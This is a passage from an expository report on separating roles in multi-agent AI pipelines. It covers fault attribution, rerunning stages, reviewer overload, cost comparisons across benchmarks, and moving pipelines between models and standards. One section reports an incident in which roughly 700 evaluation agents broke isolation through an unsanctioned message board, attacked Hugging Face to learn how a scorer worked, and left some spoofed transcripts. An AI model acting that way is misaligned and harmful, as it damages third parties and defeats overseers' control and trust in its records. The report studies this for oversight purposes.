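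Row 270 is such a case. The group asked for "the dose", meaning the daily total. The coordinator sent a worker to read five sample reports, and in all five the patients took one tablet a day. It then defined the column in `spec.md` as "the dose each patient received" and copied that line verbatim into brief 6. Batch 6 contains twelve trials in which patients took a 50 mg tablet twice a day. Worker 6 entered 50 mg, since in medicine a dose usually means the amount taken at one time.

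Any one of four changes would have prevented the error or caught it:

| Change | Would the rows be right? | Was the original step a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The group asks for the daily dose | Yes | Perhaps, but it happened before the run |
| The coordinator writes "total per day" | Yes | Arguable, since no sample report suggested a need for it |
| Worker 6 lists the twice-daily trials as an open question | Yes, once someone answers | Arguable, since its reading was the usual one |
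| The checker rejects a 50 mg row | Yes, after a repair | No, since the row fits the specification |

An annotator who applies the rule of the earliest decisive error would blame the coordinator if they count its definition as a mistake. Otherwise, they would blame worker 6 or nobody. The group's wording came earlier still, but Who&When attributes failures only to agents, so an ambiguous request can never be labeled the cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run because such failures can have several interacting causes.

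Separate roles helped here because the request, the definition, the brief and the row are four dated texts, and an auditor can see from them exactly where two meanings of "dose" became possible. But the auditor cannot tell from these texts how precise a definition should be. The group needs to set a standard for that in advance, for example that every numerical column must state its unit and time period.

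### Rerunning one stage

An auditor can also test an explanation by changing one thing and running the stage again. *Dittany* (2026) describes an earlier system, DoVer, that tests its hypotheses about failures this way. Such tests are faster when stages are separate. In *BaseCamp*, Bandara, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose a pipeline for DNA sequencing data in which six agents choose settings and interpret results, while established programs do the analysis. Each agent has its own server, so a scientist who disputes one stage can rerun it alone instead of the whole pipeline, which takes hours or days.

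For row 270, the group could give brief 6 and report 270 to five fresh workers, and give five others the same report and brief with "total per day" added to the brief. If the first five all enter 50 mg, the original wording makes the error almost certain. If they all enter 100 mg, worker 6 probably slipped. If they split, the wording is ambiguous and the result depended partly on chance. The second five show whether the new wording fixes the error. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but they take far less work than repeating the job.

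A rerun is a fair test only if the record includes the exact brief, the model version and the files the worker received. It is also less conclusive for a language model than for BaseCamp's sequencing programs, which are meant to give the same output for the same input. A model can give different answers to the same brief, so a single successful rerun proves little. If the new output differs, every later stage that used the old output has to run again.

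Some faults cannot be assigned to any one stage. In a BaseCamp example, three DNA samples pass separate quality, alignment and analysis checks, but they have too many genetic variants for samples that aligned normally. The likely explanation is contamination. A monitoring agent compares results across stages to find such inconsistencies. In the trial job, an equivalent program might detect that the dose listed in batch 6 is half that in other batches for the same drug.

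BaseCamp is useful as a design but provides no evidence of how well it works. Bandara and colleagues report detection rates and times, but they label the result tables as placeholders and the example outputs as illustrative.

### What investigators could learn from 1,200 agents

Outside investigators examined a much larger record after a real incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on the agents' conduct between 26 June and 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

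Investigators could reconstruct the scale of the incident. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously believed only one or two agents were involved.

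The investigation also revised the agents' apparent motive. In July, The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI had first reported that its agents wanted to steal a benchmark's solutions. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. A motive is harder to establish than a count because a transcript contains only what an agent wrote about its reasons.

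The first transcripts OpenAI supplied were incomplete, as the investigators noted in an earlier report. OpenAI provided a fuller set on 15 and 16 August, which METR believes greatly strengthened the findings. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. If so, investigators have to compare transcripts with records that no agent could write to.

There were also too many messages for people to read them all in the time available. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each takes 194 hours, and three people have 144 working hours in six eight-hour days.

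The message board is the most important detail for role separation. A chart of the permitted handoffs would have shown no connection between any two of these agents, so following it would have led an investigator away from the cause. Named handoffs narrow a search only if the harness blocks other channels or at least records the messages sent through them.

With about 700 participants, there may be no single decisive step to find. Identifying the responsible principal was simpler because one company ran all the agents, but that company also held the evidence. The published report states that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to rely on the investigators for that assurance. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious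 ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

### Approval without understanding

We can know which organisation ran the agents without knowing who inside it should have stopped a bad decision. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that sometimes no such person exists. They are writing about software companies where agents write changes to a program, automatic tests run on each change, and a person approves it.

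They distinguish authority from capacity. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises them as the one who makes it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand the decision and the ways it could fail well enough to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists for decision $D$ if it took effect and nobody had both:

$$\text{Occurred}(D) \;\wedge\; \forall E:\ \neg\big(\text{Authority}(E,D) \wedge \text{Capacity}(E,D)\big)$$

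A reviewer's signature can reflect understanding as long as decisions don't need approval faster than the reviewer can properly examine them. Suppose a member of the research group needs six minutes to compare a row with its report, so she can check 10 rows an hour. The trial job produced 500 rows in about six hours, or about 83 an hour. To keep up, she would have to approve a row about every 43 seconds.

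Romanchuk and Bondar argue that past some ratio of $G$ to $H$, review becomes a ritual. The reviewer still signs, but based on signals such as "all tests passed". The log contains the same approval event whether she read the work or only saw the signal, so an auditor cannot later tell which happened.

A coordinator can add to this confusion because it usually fulfils a coordination contract, which requires the agents to follow the procedure and finish, rather than a verification contract, which would require the output to be correct. In Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code, a task is complete when the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks are open and the declaration has not changed for two rounds. Worker 3's receipt in the trial job fully met the coordination contract, although the patient counts were wrong.

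When something goes wrong, each participant can blame another. The reviewer relied on the tests, the tests depended on what the agents reported, and the coordinator confirmed only that the agents had finished. Each part did its job, but no person both approved the decision and understood it.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements and say their argument needs none because the conclusion follows from their assumptions. This is fair for the basic claim that if decisions arrive faster than people can examine them, some will go through unexamined. But they do need evidence for their claims that review collapses at a threshold instead of getting gradually worse, and that adding automatic tests makes matters worse because reviewers then look at test results instead of the work.

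A test can also free a reviewer's time. If a program has checked that every effect size lies within its confidence interval, she can spend longer on the patient counts. She might instead approve more rows per hour, depending on her and her employer, and an experiment could measure which happens. Overload may not fully explain why reviewers approve so readily, since the human checkers in TeamBench approved nearly everything even though each session involved only one submission.

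### One owner for a whole batch

Romanchuk and Bondar see three options. An organisation can slow the agents down until people can keep up, which loses much of the benefit of automation. It can accept liability for whatever follows from letting the system approve its own work. Or it can make a named person responsible for a whole batch or system instead of for each decision.

Batch-level ownership is the most promising of these for work like the trial job, because the owner would make and have to understand one decision, whether to publish the table, instead of 500 decisions about rows. She could read the specification and the ten briefs, then check 85 rows that the harness draws at random. If all 85 pass, she has good grounds to say that fewer than 3% of the rows differ from the specification. At six minutes a row, checking them takes eight and a half hours, compared with 50 hours for the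 whole table.

The proposal works less well for the decisions that most concern Romanchuk and Bondar, which are irreversible or costly when wrong, such as payments. An owner who accepts 500 payments at a 3% tolerance has accepted up to 15 wrong ones, and a spot check would probably miss a single disastrous one. Large payments would still need individual approval, and the owner's signature could cover only small, recoverable ones.

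Ownership can become a ritual too. If checking a batch takes a day and the pipeline produces five batches a day, the same inequality holds for batches as for rows. Romanchuk and Bondar do not say how large a batch should be or how its owner would come to understand it. For the owner to do more than take the blame, an organisation would at least have to limit the number of batches per owner, pay for the checks and let the owner refuse a batch without penalty.

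When the cause is hard to assign, though, having an owner is clearly better than searching for the instance at fault. The owner would owe readers a correction for the twelve doses in batch 6 whether the fault lay in the coordinator's definition or in worker 6's reading of it. She would use the trace to decide what to change before the next run, probably the definition, since every later worker will read it.

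## What does separating the roles cost in quality, time and money?

The trial job took 617 readings, 23% more than the 500 a single agent would need to read each report once. The extra readings came from a worker who read five reports so that the coordinator could write its specification, the first checker, who read 50, the repairs, which took 51, and the second checker, who read 11. Checking accounts for 61 of these, and a careful group would want those with a single agent too. Another 55 were needed because the coordinator could not open the reports: the five samples and the 50 reports in batch 3, which a new worker had to read again because brief 3 was missing a word.

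In return, the group got its table sooner, in about six hours including repairs. A single agent working at Worker 3's pace of 99 minutes for 50 reports would have needed 16.5 hours for all 500. But few jobs are this easy to divide, and in one experiment adding a coordinator halved the success rate.

### Where the extra cost comes from

Every new instance has to learn the context for its task before it can start. Garg describes a session in which four subagents worked on a .NET program. Two of them had different tasks and files, but each first had to work out the same architecture and testing conventions. Garg concludes that tasks requiring the same knowledge should usually stay with one agent, even when they look separable. The trial job had little of this overhead because its workers needed only a page of definitions.

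Briefs also leave things out. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the lead agent's brief was little more than "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. A longer brief would have prevented that, but not the wrong doses in batch 6, because the coordinator had no information about trials with two tablets a day. Workers also don't always use a full brief. In TeamBench, most of the planners' critical terms never appeared in the workers' commands.

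An instance that does the work learns things that no brief contains, so separating the roles can leave other instances without that knowledge. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes this problem at Cognition, the company he co-founded, which sells the coding agent Devin. Manager instances tend to give overly detailed instructions, which backfires when they know little about the code. They also assume that workers have information that only the manager has. By default, a worker's discovery does not reach the other workers. This problem is hardest to avoid with a pure coordinator, because it is barred from doing the work and so does not gain the knowledge that comes from doing it.

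Separating roles can also add waiting time. Anthropic's lead agent started a set of workers and paused until all of them had finished, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. Garg reports that parallel work took about 12 minutes instead of about 25, but those figures cover only the three subagents that had finished, while a fourth was still running.

Finally, the coordinator has to take in the subagents' results. During Garg's session, it suggested checking on the subagents, and the tool it used copied one subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the coordinator's context. A second status check did the same. The copied text stayed in the context for every later turn. When Garg asked the coordinator to review the session, it ranked these transcripts as a larger cost than the duplicated work of four subagents. Garg had no token counts for individual calls and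 treats the ranking as a hypothesis. New rules in Garg's instruction file limit launches to two to four agents at a time, ban polling them for status, and forbid commands that affect the whole repository while several agents are writing to it.

### Token bills

The best-known figures on token use come from Anthropic's account, which is now more than a year old. Its single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches.

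Anthropic attributes the team's 90.2% advantage mainly to its greater token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Anthropic did not report how a single agent would have done with as many tokens as the team, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from dividing the work.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) has newer figures, from teams of agents that built web applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew, so a team of eight still cost more than a smaller one. For example, if two agents use a million tokens and eight use two million, the bill doubles even though the average per agent halves.

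### A comparison of 260 configurations

Researchers at Google and MIT made the broadest comparison of single agents and teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested five arrangements:

- one agent;
- three independent agents, whose answers the software joins end to end;
- a coordinator that directs three workers for up to five rounds;
- three agents that debate for three rounds;
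- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some messages between workers.

The study tested nine models from three vendors in each arrangement on four benchmarks, and eight of the models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The tools and prompts were the same throughout. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for a team with a coordinator.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Coordinator and workers | Relative change |
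|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

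The two extremes differ in how easily the task can be divided. A financial question splits into regulatory news, company filings and operations, which three workers can research at the same time. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the last. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. In the team, a coordinator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different workers, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. The team's token budget was fixed, so messages about these subtasks left fewer tokens for reasoning.

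The finance result supports working in parallel more than having a coordinator, because the independent agents improved on the single agent by about 57% with nobody directing them. The study's coordinator also combined the workers' findings into the final answer, which a pure coordinator would have to leave to another instance. For software and command-line work, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so the 3.1% loss on bug fixing could easily be due to chance.

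The added work is clearer. On the four benchmarks in the original version, teams with a coordinator succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but took 27.7 turns per task instead of 7.2. Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that the teams had about a third as many successes per token, but the turn count is the safer figure. The token result is hard to reconcile with their statement that every arrangement had the same token budget, because equal budgets and nearly equal success rates would give nearly equal successes per token.

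They say their most robust pattern is that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The coordinator helped on none of the three benchmarks above that threshold. Below it, the coordinator helped a great deal on one benchmark, made no difference on another and did harm on the third. The statistical support is also weaker than they suggest. The effect that survived their strictest test shows only that tasks which are easy for one agent are easier for every arrangement. The effect that would show teams losing their advantage as single agents improve did not survive that test (p = 0.105). However, the rule did match the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two later benchmarks.

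Newer models may also coordinate better. A coordinator had made no difference on average in web research, but it raised success from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 44% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The researchers' formula for choosing an arrangement was right for 87% of held-out configurations, but for all three newer models it selected the hybrid, which was never the best. Anyone choosing between one agent and a team today would learn more from a small trial with their own model than from the formula.

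### What "17.2 times" means

The study's most quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a coordinator. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary for general readers, explains amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. If that is right, a coordinator would stop most errors, which would be a strong argument for paying for one.

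The paper's formal definition is different. The factor measures how much extra computational work arises from failures of coordination between agents, estimated from the tokens in their transcripts, with a single agent set at 1. It does not count wrong answers. The paper has a separate measure for those:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{failure rate of the team}}{\text{failure rate of one agent}}$$

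On the original four benchmarks, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so no team could fail 17 times as often. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often as the single agent. Teams with a coordinator failed 53.7% of the time, or 1.01 times as often. The paper reports a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio.

The 17.2 is puzzling even as a measure of extra work, because the independent agents exchanged no messages and Kim, Gu and colleagues reported a coordination failure rate of zero for them. The factor also had no significant effect of its own on performance in the statistical model. The omission rates are a better argument for the coordinator. An omission is an agent's failure to use something that it or another agent has already established. The rate was 24.1% among independent agents and 8.3% with a coordinator that compared the workers' results.

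### One agent with a continuous context

In June 2025, Cognition argued against dividing work among agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misunderstands its part and builds a background in the style of Super Mario. The other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Sending both agents the full request might prevent the misunderstanding, but the bird and the background could still clash, because each agent makes small decisions about style and unusual cases that nobody wrote down. Yan recommends having one agent do all the work in sequence, so that its earlier decisions are in its context when it makes later ones.

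His best evidence comes from an earlier attempt at separating roles. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread descriptions that were even slightly ambiguous. By 2025, tools more often had a single model decide on the edit and make it.

A continuous context also loses information once the job outgrows it. Yan proposes having another model condense the history into its key decisions, but admits that this is hard to get right. Shah and Kathrotia cite heavy losses from condensing, which suggests that a long single run may lose as much as a careless brief. The comparison therefore depends on the length of the job, since the Flappy Bird game fits in one context but 500 trial reports probably do not.

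In September 2025, Yan was still making the same case in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which compares passing context between agents to a game of telephone. Anthropic had published its account the day after Yan's original essay, and it disagreed with him less than the two titles suggest. It also considered most programming a poor fit for teams of agents, because few parts of the work can be done in parallel.

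By April 2026, Yan had partly changed his view, reporting that teams work when only one agent writes and the others advise or criticise. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, about 58% of them severe, and does best when it starts without the writer's context. Cognition did not publish how many of the agent's reports were false or how many bugs Devin would have found by rereading its own work. Both figures would be useful, because in Song's experiment a fresh session reviewed text hardly better than the session that wrote it. Devin can now manage other copies of itself on larger projects, though Yan says that making such a team coherent still takes a lot of work. He remains sceptical of loosely organised swarms.

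Yan's newer position allows role separation because it limits the number of writers, not the number of roles. One worker can write a whole program in a continuous context while a second instance checks it and a third keeps the records. Separating the roles this way adds little time or expense beyond the review. Most of the losses discussed in this debate come from splitting the writing among several workers, and the rule against approving one's own work doesn't require that.

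### Expensive coordinator, cheap workers

Supporters answer the complaint about cost by pointing out that a pipeline can use an expensive model for the few difficult decisions and a cheap one for the rest. Whether this saves money is a matter of arithmetic. Let $c$ be the coordinator's tokens and $w$ the tokens of all the workers and checkers, both as multiples of what a single expensive agent would use. If the expensive model costs $r$ times as much per token as the cheap one, the pipeline is cheaper when

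$$c + \frac{w}{r} < 1$$

Suppose the pipeline uses 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent, the ratio in Anthropic's figures, and the coordinator uses a tenth of the pipeline's tokens. Then $c$ is 0.375 and $w$ is 3.375. With a price ratio of 5, the pipeline costs 5% more than the expensive agent alone. With a ratio of 10, it costs 29% less, but that saving disappears if the cheap workers have to do everything twice.

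The saving is worthwhile only if quality does not drop. *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORAL, a system whose coordinator is close to the pure kind. The coordinator can only exchange messages with four other agents and submit the final answer, so it cannot search the web, open documents or run code. The paper compared CORAL with OWL, an established system in which engineers fix the workflow in advance, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and calculation.

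| Tasks solved out of 165 | CORAL | OWL |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model (Grok 4.1 Fast) in every role | 106 | 106 |
| Weaker model (GPT-4.1 Mini) as workers | 105 | 91 |

With weaker workers, CORAL solved one fewer task and OWL solved 15 fewer. An example from the logs may explain the difference. A worker had to list all the winners of the American television show *Survivor* with their dates of birth, and some of the dates were missing. OWL counted the subtask as done, while CORAL's coordinator detected the missing dates and requested them. On tasks that needed more than 600,000 tokens, CORAL also used fewer tokens than OWL, which often repeated finished subtasks after a failure.

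These results do not show a saving in money. Ren and colleagues report tokens but no prices, and they describe the workers' model as weaker without calling it cheaper. They did not compare the system with a single agent, and several of them work for Coral Protocol, whose messaging tools the system uses. The coordinator also did some of the work itself, although its list of tools implies that it only coordinated. When a worker returned albums from 1999 for a question about albums released before 1999, the coordinator removed them from the list instead of leaving the correction to a worker.

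Kim, Gu and colleagues got much worse results from the same idea on web research. They mixed a strong and a weak model from each vendor:

| Success rate | Strong model in every role | Strong coordinator, weak workers | Weak coordinator, strong workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 37% | 42% |
| Google | 37% | 18% | 23% |

For all three vendors, giving the strong model to the workers was better than giving it to the coordinator. Each difference is only 2 to 5 percentage points on 100 tasks, so the ranking is tentative. A chart in the same paper also shows Anthropic's all-strong team at 32% instead of 43%. Using weak workers causes a much larger drop, at least for OpenAI and Google.

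The two studies' results may differ because CORAL's coordinator could do more about poor work. It had half an hour per task and could keep sending questions back, while the coordinator in the Google and MIT study had at most five rounds and the average budget was 4,800 tokens. If so, cheap workers are good value only when the coordinator can recognise a bad result, for example with checkers like those in the trial job, and has enough time and budget to request another.

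Cognition tried the reverse arrangement, in which a cheap model does the work and consults an expensive one when needed. Pairing its own SWE-1.5 model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the adviser closed only a small part of the gap in quality. SWE-1.5 often failed to consult the adviser when it should have, or sent it the wrong questions. Yan reports better results when both models are strong and each handles what it does best, which improves quality but saves little.

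### When an auditable run is worth the price

Separating roles has the smallest drawbacks when a worker can finish one part without knowing how the others turned out. This is true of trial reports but not of the steps in a crafting recipe. The coordinator also has to be able to put the instructions in a brief. A brief can specify "patients randomised", but a game's style takes shape as somebody builds it, so a coordinator that never sees the code is badly placed to describe that style in advance.

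The time and money spent checking a part matter as much as what is spent producing it. In Factory's published run, checking took far more time than coordination, so checks are the first place to look for savings in an auditable run. A checker can quickly compare a table row with a page, and a sample of rows is informative because the rows are alike. If the output is a ten-chapter argument, the checker may need to read every chapter, because the chapters have to agree with one another.

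The group should also test how well a single agent does the job. Giving one agent 20 of the reports and comparing its rows with the originals would take an afternoon. If nearly all the rows are right, a pipeline is unlikely to produce a better table, and the group would be paying for speed and evidence.

For tightly linked work, a cheaper arrangement provides much of that evidence. One worker does everything in a continuous context, the harness logs its actions, and a fresh checker without write access judges the result. A program can start both instances and keep the record, so an auditor can confirm that no instance approved its own work. She can search the worker's log for the source of a fault, though she can't narrow it down to one worker as she could if ten had shared the task. There are also no briefs between workers that could have left out a word.

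Whether even this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected error would do and on whether an outsider will ask how the result was produced. A group that publishes a table doctors may use can easily justify 55 extra readings. A single agent is enough if the same table is a private draft that a colleague will check line by line against the reports.

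## Can the pipeline be moved to other models and tools?

A group that has produced a specification, briefs and checks will want to reuse them, but its original model may no longer be available. In *Persona—Execution Separation*, Xi (2026) reports that a provider retired the weights behind the model name `deepseek-v4-flash` on 10 September 2026 and now routes requests for that name to a successor, with no signal to the caller. The surrounding software can disappear too, as Roo Code's users found.

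Moving a pipeline can mean any of four things:

- replacing the model in one role and leaving the rest alone;
- changing the harness;
- resuming a half-finished run under a new coordinator;
- giving the records to an outside auditor who has none of the original software.

Separate roles are supposed to make it easier to move a pipeline to other models and tools, because each role has a written contract and the state of the run is in files. A single agent's definitions, plan and progress may exist only in its context, and a replacement would then have to reconstruct them from a transcript.

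### Replacing one worker's model

A role contract lists inputs, outputs, permissions and acceptance tests. For the workers in the trial job, it could look like this:

```
role:          extractor
inputs:        spec.md; one brief; the 50 reports named in the brief
outputs:       rows-NN.csv (50 rows, six columns) and receipt-NN.json
permissions:   read the inputs; write the two outputs; nothing else
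format test:   a program finds 50 rows, no empty cells, valid page numbers
trial test:    40 reports with known answers; at most 1 wrong row
batch test:    a checker compares 5 random rows with the reports
```

A brief covers one batch, while the contract applies to every worker in the role. The contract doesn't name a model, because the harness chooses the model and logs the choice for each run.

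Suppose a year later the group wants to add 500 new reports and has to use a new model for the workers. It changes one line in the harness's settings and runs the trial test. The new model returns 40 well-formed rows, but six are wrong, all in the column for the main outcome. In those six trials, the investigators named one main outcome in advance and then opened their summary with a different one that looked better. `spec.md` specifies only "the main outcome", and nobody had noticed that this definition was incomplete because the old model always took the outcome from the methods section.

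The group knew where to look for the fault because the coordinator, the checker and the rest of the contract had stayed the same, and the known answers exposed it before it reached 500 rows. The repair is a more precise definition, which the group should test on other reports, since a definition written to fix six particular rows will probably fix those six even if it fails on others. Preparing 40 known answers takes about four hours at six minutes a row. They provide only a rough screen, since a model that gets 11% of rows wrong would still pass about one time in 20.

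### Changing the harness

Several open standards cover the connections between a harness and everything around it:

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent calls tools and reads data sources | Which role should have which tool |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How one agent finds another, gives it a task and receives the result | Whether the result is right |
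| AGENTS.md | How a project gives its conventions and instructions to agents | Enforced permissions and acceptance tests |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Names for the fields in a trace | How long to keep the trace, and who may alter it |

If the group keeps its trial reports behind a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, any harness that supports MCP can reach them without a new connector. The current version of the protocol, 2026-07-28 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), removes sessions, so each request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. It also deprecates MCP's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least twelve months. A pipeline that uses this feature to collect its tools' logs will need another way to collect them.

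A2A standardizes delegation between agents, as MCP standardizes access to tools. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. Microsoft (2026) advertises that a developer can swap a local agent for a remote A2A agent "without touching the calling code". Even if the code stays the same, the remote agent may interpret "number of patients" differently from the local one.

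Open standards also change, and adapting to each change takes work. The move from A2A 0.3 to 1.0 was a breaking change for the software company MuleSoft, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026). The company's 2 November update still targets version 1.0.0. A client that leaves out the version header counts as a 0.3 client, so an old harness and a new agent can fail to connect even though both use A2A.

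None of these standards is a common format for a whole role contract. Of the projects described in Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), AGENTS.md comes closest, but it describes what a project expects of agents, not what a particular agent may do.

Gölles (2026), in *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge*, describes his nine agents, which prepare meetings, quotes and content. Each agent is a Claude Code folder containing a text file with its role and rules, a settings file with its permissions, a status board and an inbox. Agents hand over work by putting files in each other's inboxes. The role descriptions and the handed-over files could move to another harness almost unchanged. The permissions are in Claude Code's own format, so somebody would have to translate them, and a new harness might ignore a rule it doesn't recognise without reporting an error.

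Gölles trusts other limits more, and these would still apply after a move. His agents' email account has permission to write drafts but not to send them. Microsoft's mail service enforces this, whichever harness makes the request. A pipeline is safer and easier to move if the systems its agents act on enforce the strictest limits.

### Taking over a half-finished run

If the trial job's coordinator had stopped at 13:05, three minutes after the first verdicts arrived, a replacement would have needed none of its context. The replacement could have read the request, the specification, the briefs, the log and `verdicts-1.csv`. It would have found four failed rows and no repair order, and it could have found the missing word by comparing brief 3 with the specification.

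If the coordinator stopped after sending the repair order but before logging it, the replacement would order the same repair again. Here that would waste 51 readings, but in a pipeline that makes payments it could pay a bill twice. The harness can prevent this by giving each order an identifier, logging the order before sending it, and refusing to carry out two orders with the same identifier.

In the new version of MCP, when a tool keeps state between calls, the server issues an explicit handle that the model passes back with the next call. Previously, the server could tie that state to a session the instance could not see. A coordinator can write the handle in the log for its successor, though the successor may still need permission to use it. In A2A, each task has an identifier, and a client can request the task's current state. A finished task accepts no further messages, so a repair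 has to be a new task. The sample servers in Ghumare's guide keep tasks in memory, which is fine for a demonstration, but a restart would erase the run's state.

A replacement model receives only what was recorded in the files. If the coordinator had inferred that reports from one journal might use unusual dose units but had not yet recorded this, the information would be lost. Gölles's agents resume from saved checkpoints after waiting for an answer, but they keep the same role and harness, which is easier than handing over to a different model.

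### Records that an outsider can read

The statistician from the earlier audit should not need an account with the original vendor. Plain files such as `spec.md` and the briefs are easy to hand over, but traces are harder because each harness can use different names for the trace fields.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to solve this, but they are unfinished. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release there as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes so far by version. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and later versions added a standard event for evaluations and conventions for MCP calls. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing software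 on version 1.36 or earlier should not change what it emits by default. Two harnesses can therefore follow the conventions but use different names, and an auditor who searches for only one name would miss every call that the other harness logged.

MCP now fixes the names of the fields that connect one trace to the next. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* explains that this lets an auditor follow a tool call from the agent's software through the MCP server to whatever that server calls. The auditor can do this only if each system along the way keeps its part of the trace.

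A2A makes agents easier to replace but harder to audit. Ghumare explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller does not see its model, tools, memory or plan. If the group hired an outside company's agent for batch 6, the log would show the task, its changes of state and the returned rows, but not which pages the agent had opened or whether the company had changed its model halfway through. The group would have to require a fuller record in its agreement with the company.

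The model name in a log is weak evidence of which model answered a call. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the title of a logged model call should contain the name of the model that the caller requested. After the rerouting in September, a request for `deepseek-v4-flash` went to a different model. Xi concludes that the log should also contain the provider-reported identifier of the model that answered.

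### One separated design on five models

Xi's paper has the most direct test of a separated design across models. It splits one agent into a persona (its instructions, tone and self-presentation) and an execution side, which follows a fixed procedure and keeps the audit log. These roles differ from those of planner, worker and checker. The two sides communicate only through a controlled bridge, which passes on work orders and returns status summaries. The aim is to let staff edit the persona freely without having to re-approve the audited work.

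In one experiment, agents had to generate code, check its syntax and report the result. When Xi changed the persona's programming style, the code's style changed to match, but the sequence of tools, the approvals and the structure of the log stayed the same in all 25 rounds, five with each of five models from four providers. When Xi then connected the persona to the procedure and added an instruction to skip a step, the sequence changed in all 25 rounds.

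Xi calls the 25 unchanged rounds a check of the construction, because the persona's text could not affect the procedure. The rounds would have come out the same even with a model that wrote useless code. The result is still relevant to portability, since permissions and log structure that depend on ordinary software should stay the same when the model changes. Xi did not measure whether the five models did equally good work.

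A second experiment depended more on the models. In a pilot system at a financial firm, the agent had to retrieve documents and write a memo for an investment committee.

| Model | Attempts | Lost to provider or connection faults | Remaining runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 13 | 0 | 13 of 13 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| kimi-k3 | 10 | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| glm-5.3 | 5 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
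| qwen3.8-max | 8 | 4 | 0 of 4 |

Qwen3.8-max kept repeating its search until it reached the round limit, although it had finished all five rounds of the coding task. Xi first blamed the model and then its temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. A follow-up with eight runs per condition supported neither explanation, and Xi withdrew both. Testing this model only on the coding task would not have revealed the problem.

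The faults also show that a swap requires more than changing a name in a settings file. Some of the models do not accept the temperature setting used for the others, and Xi had to make two small repairs to the connecting software, both of which took less than a day. More broadly, the evidence is limited because the system was a pilot run by its own developers and Xi had no system without role separation for comparison.

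### Replaceable models in a fixed sequence

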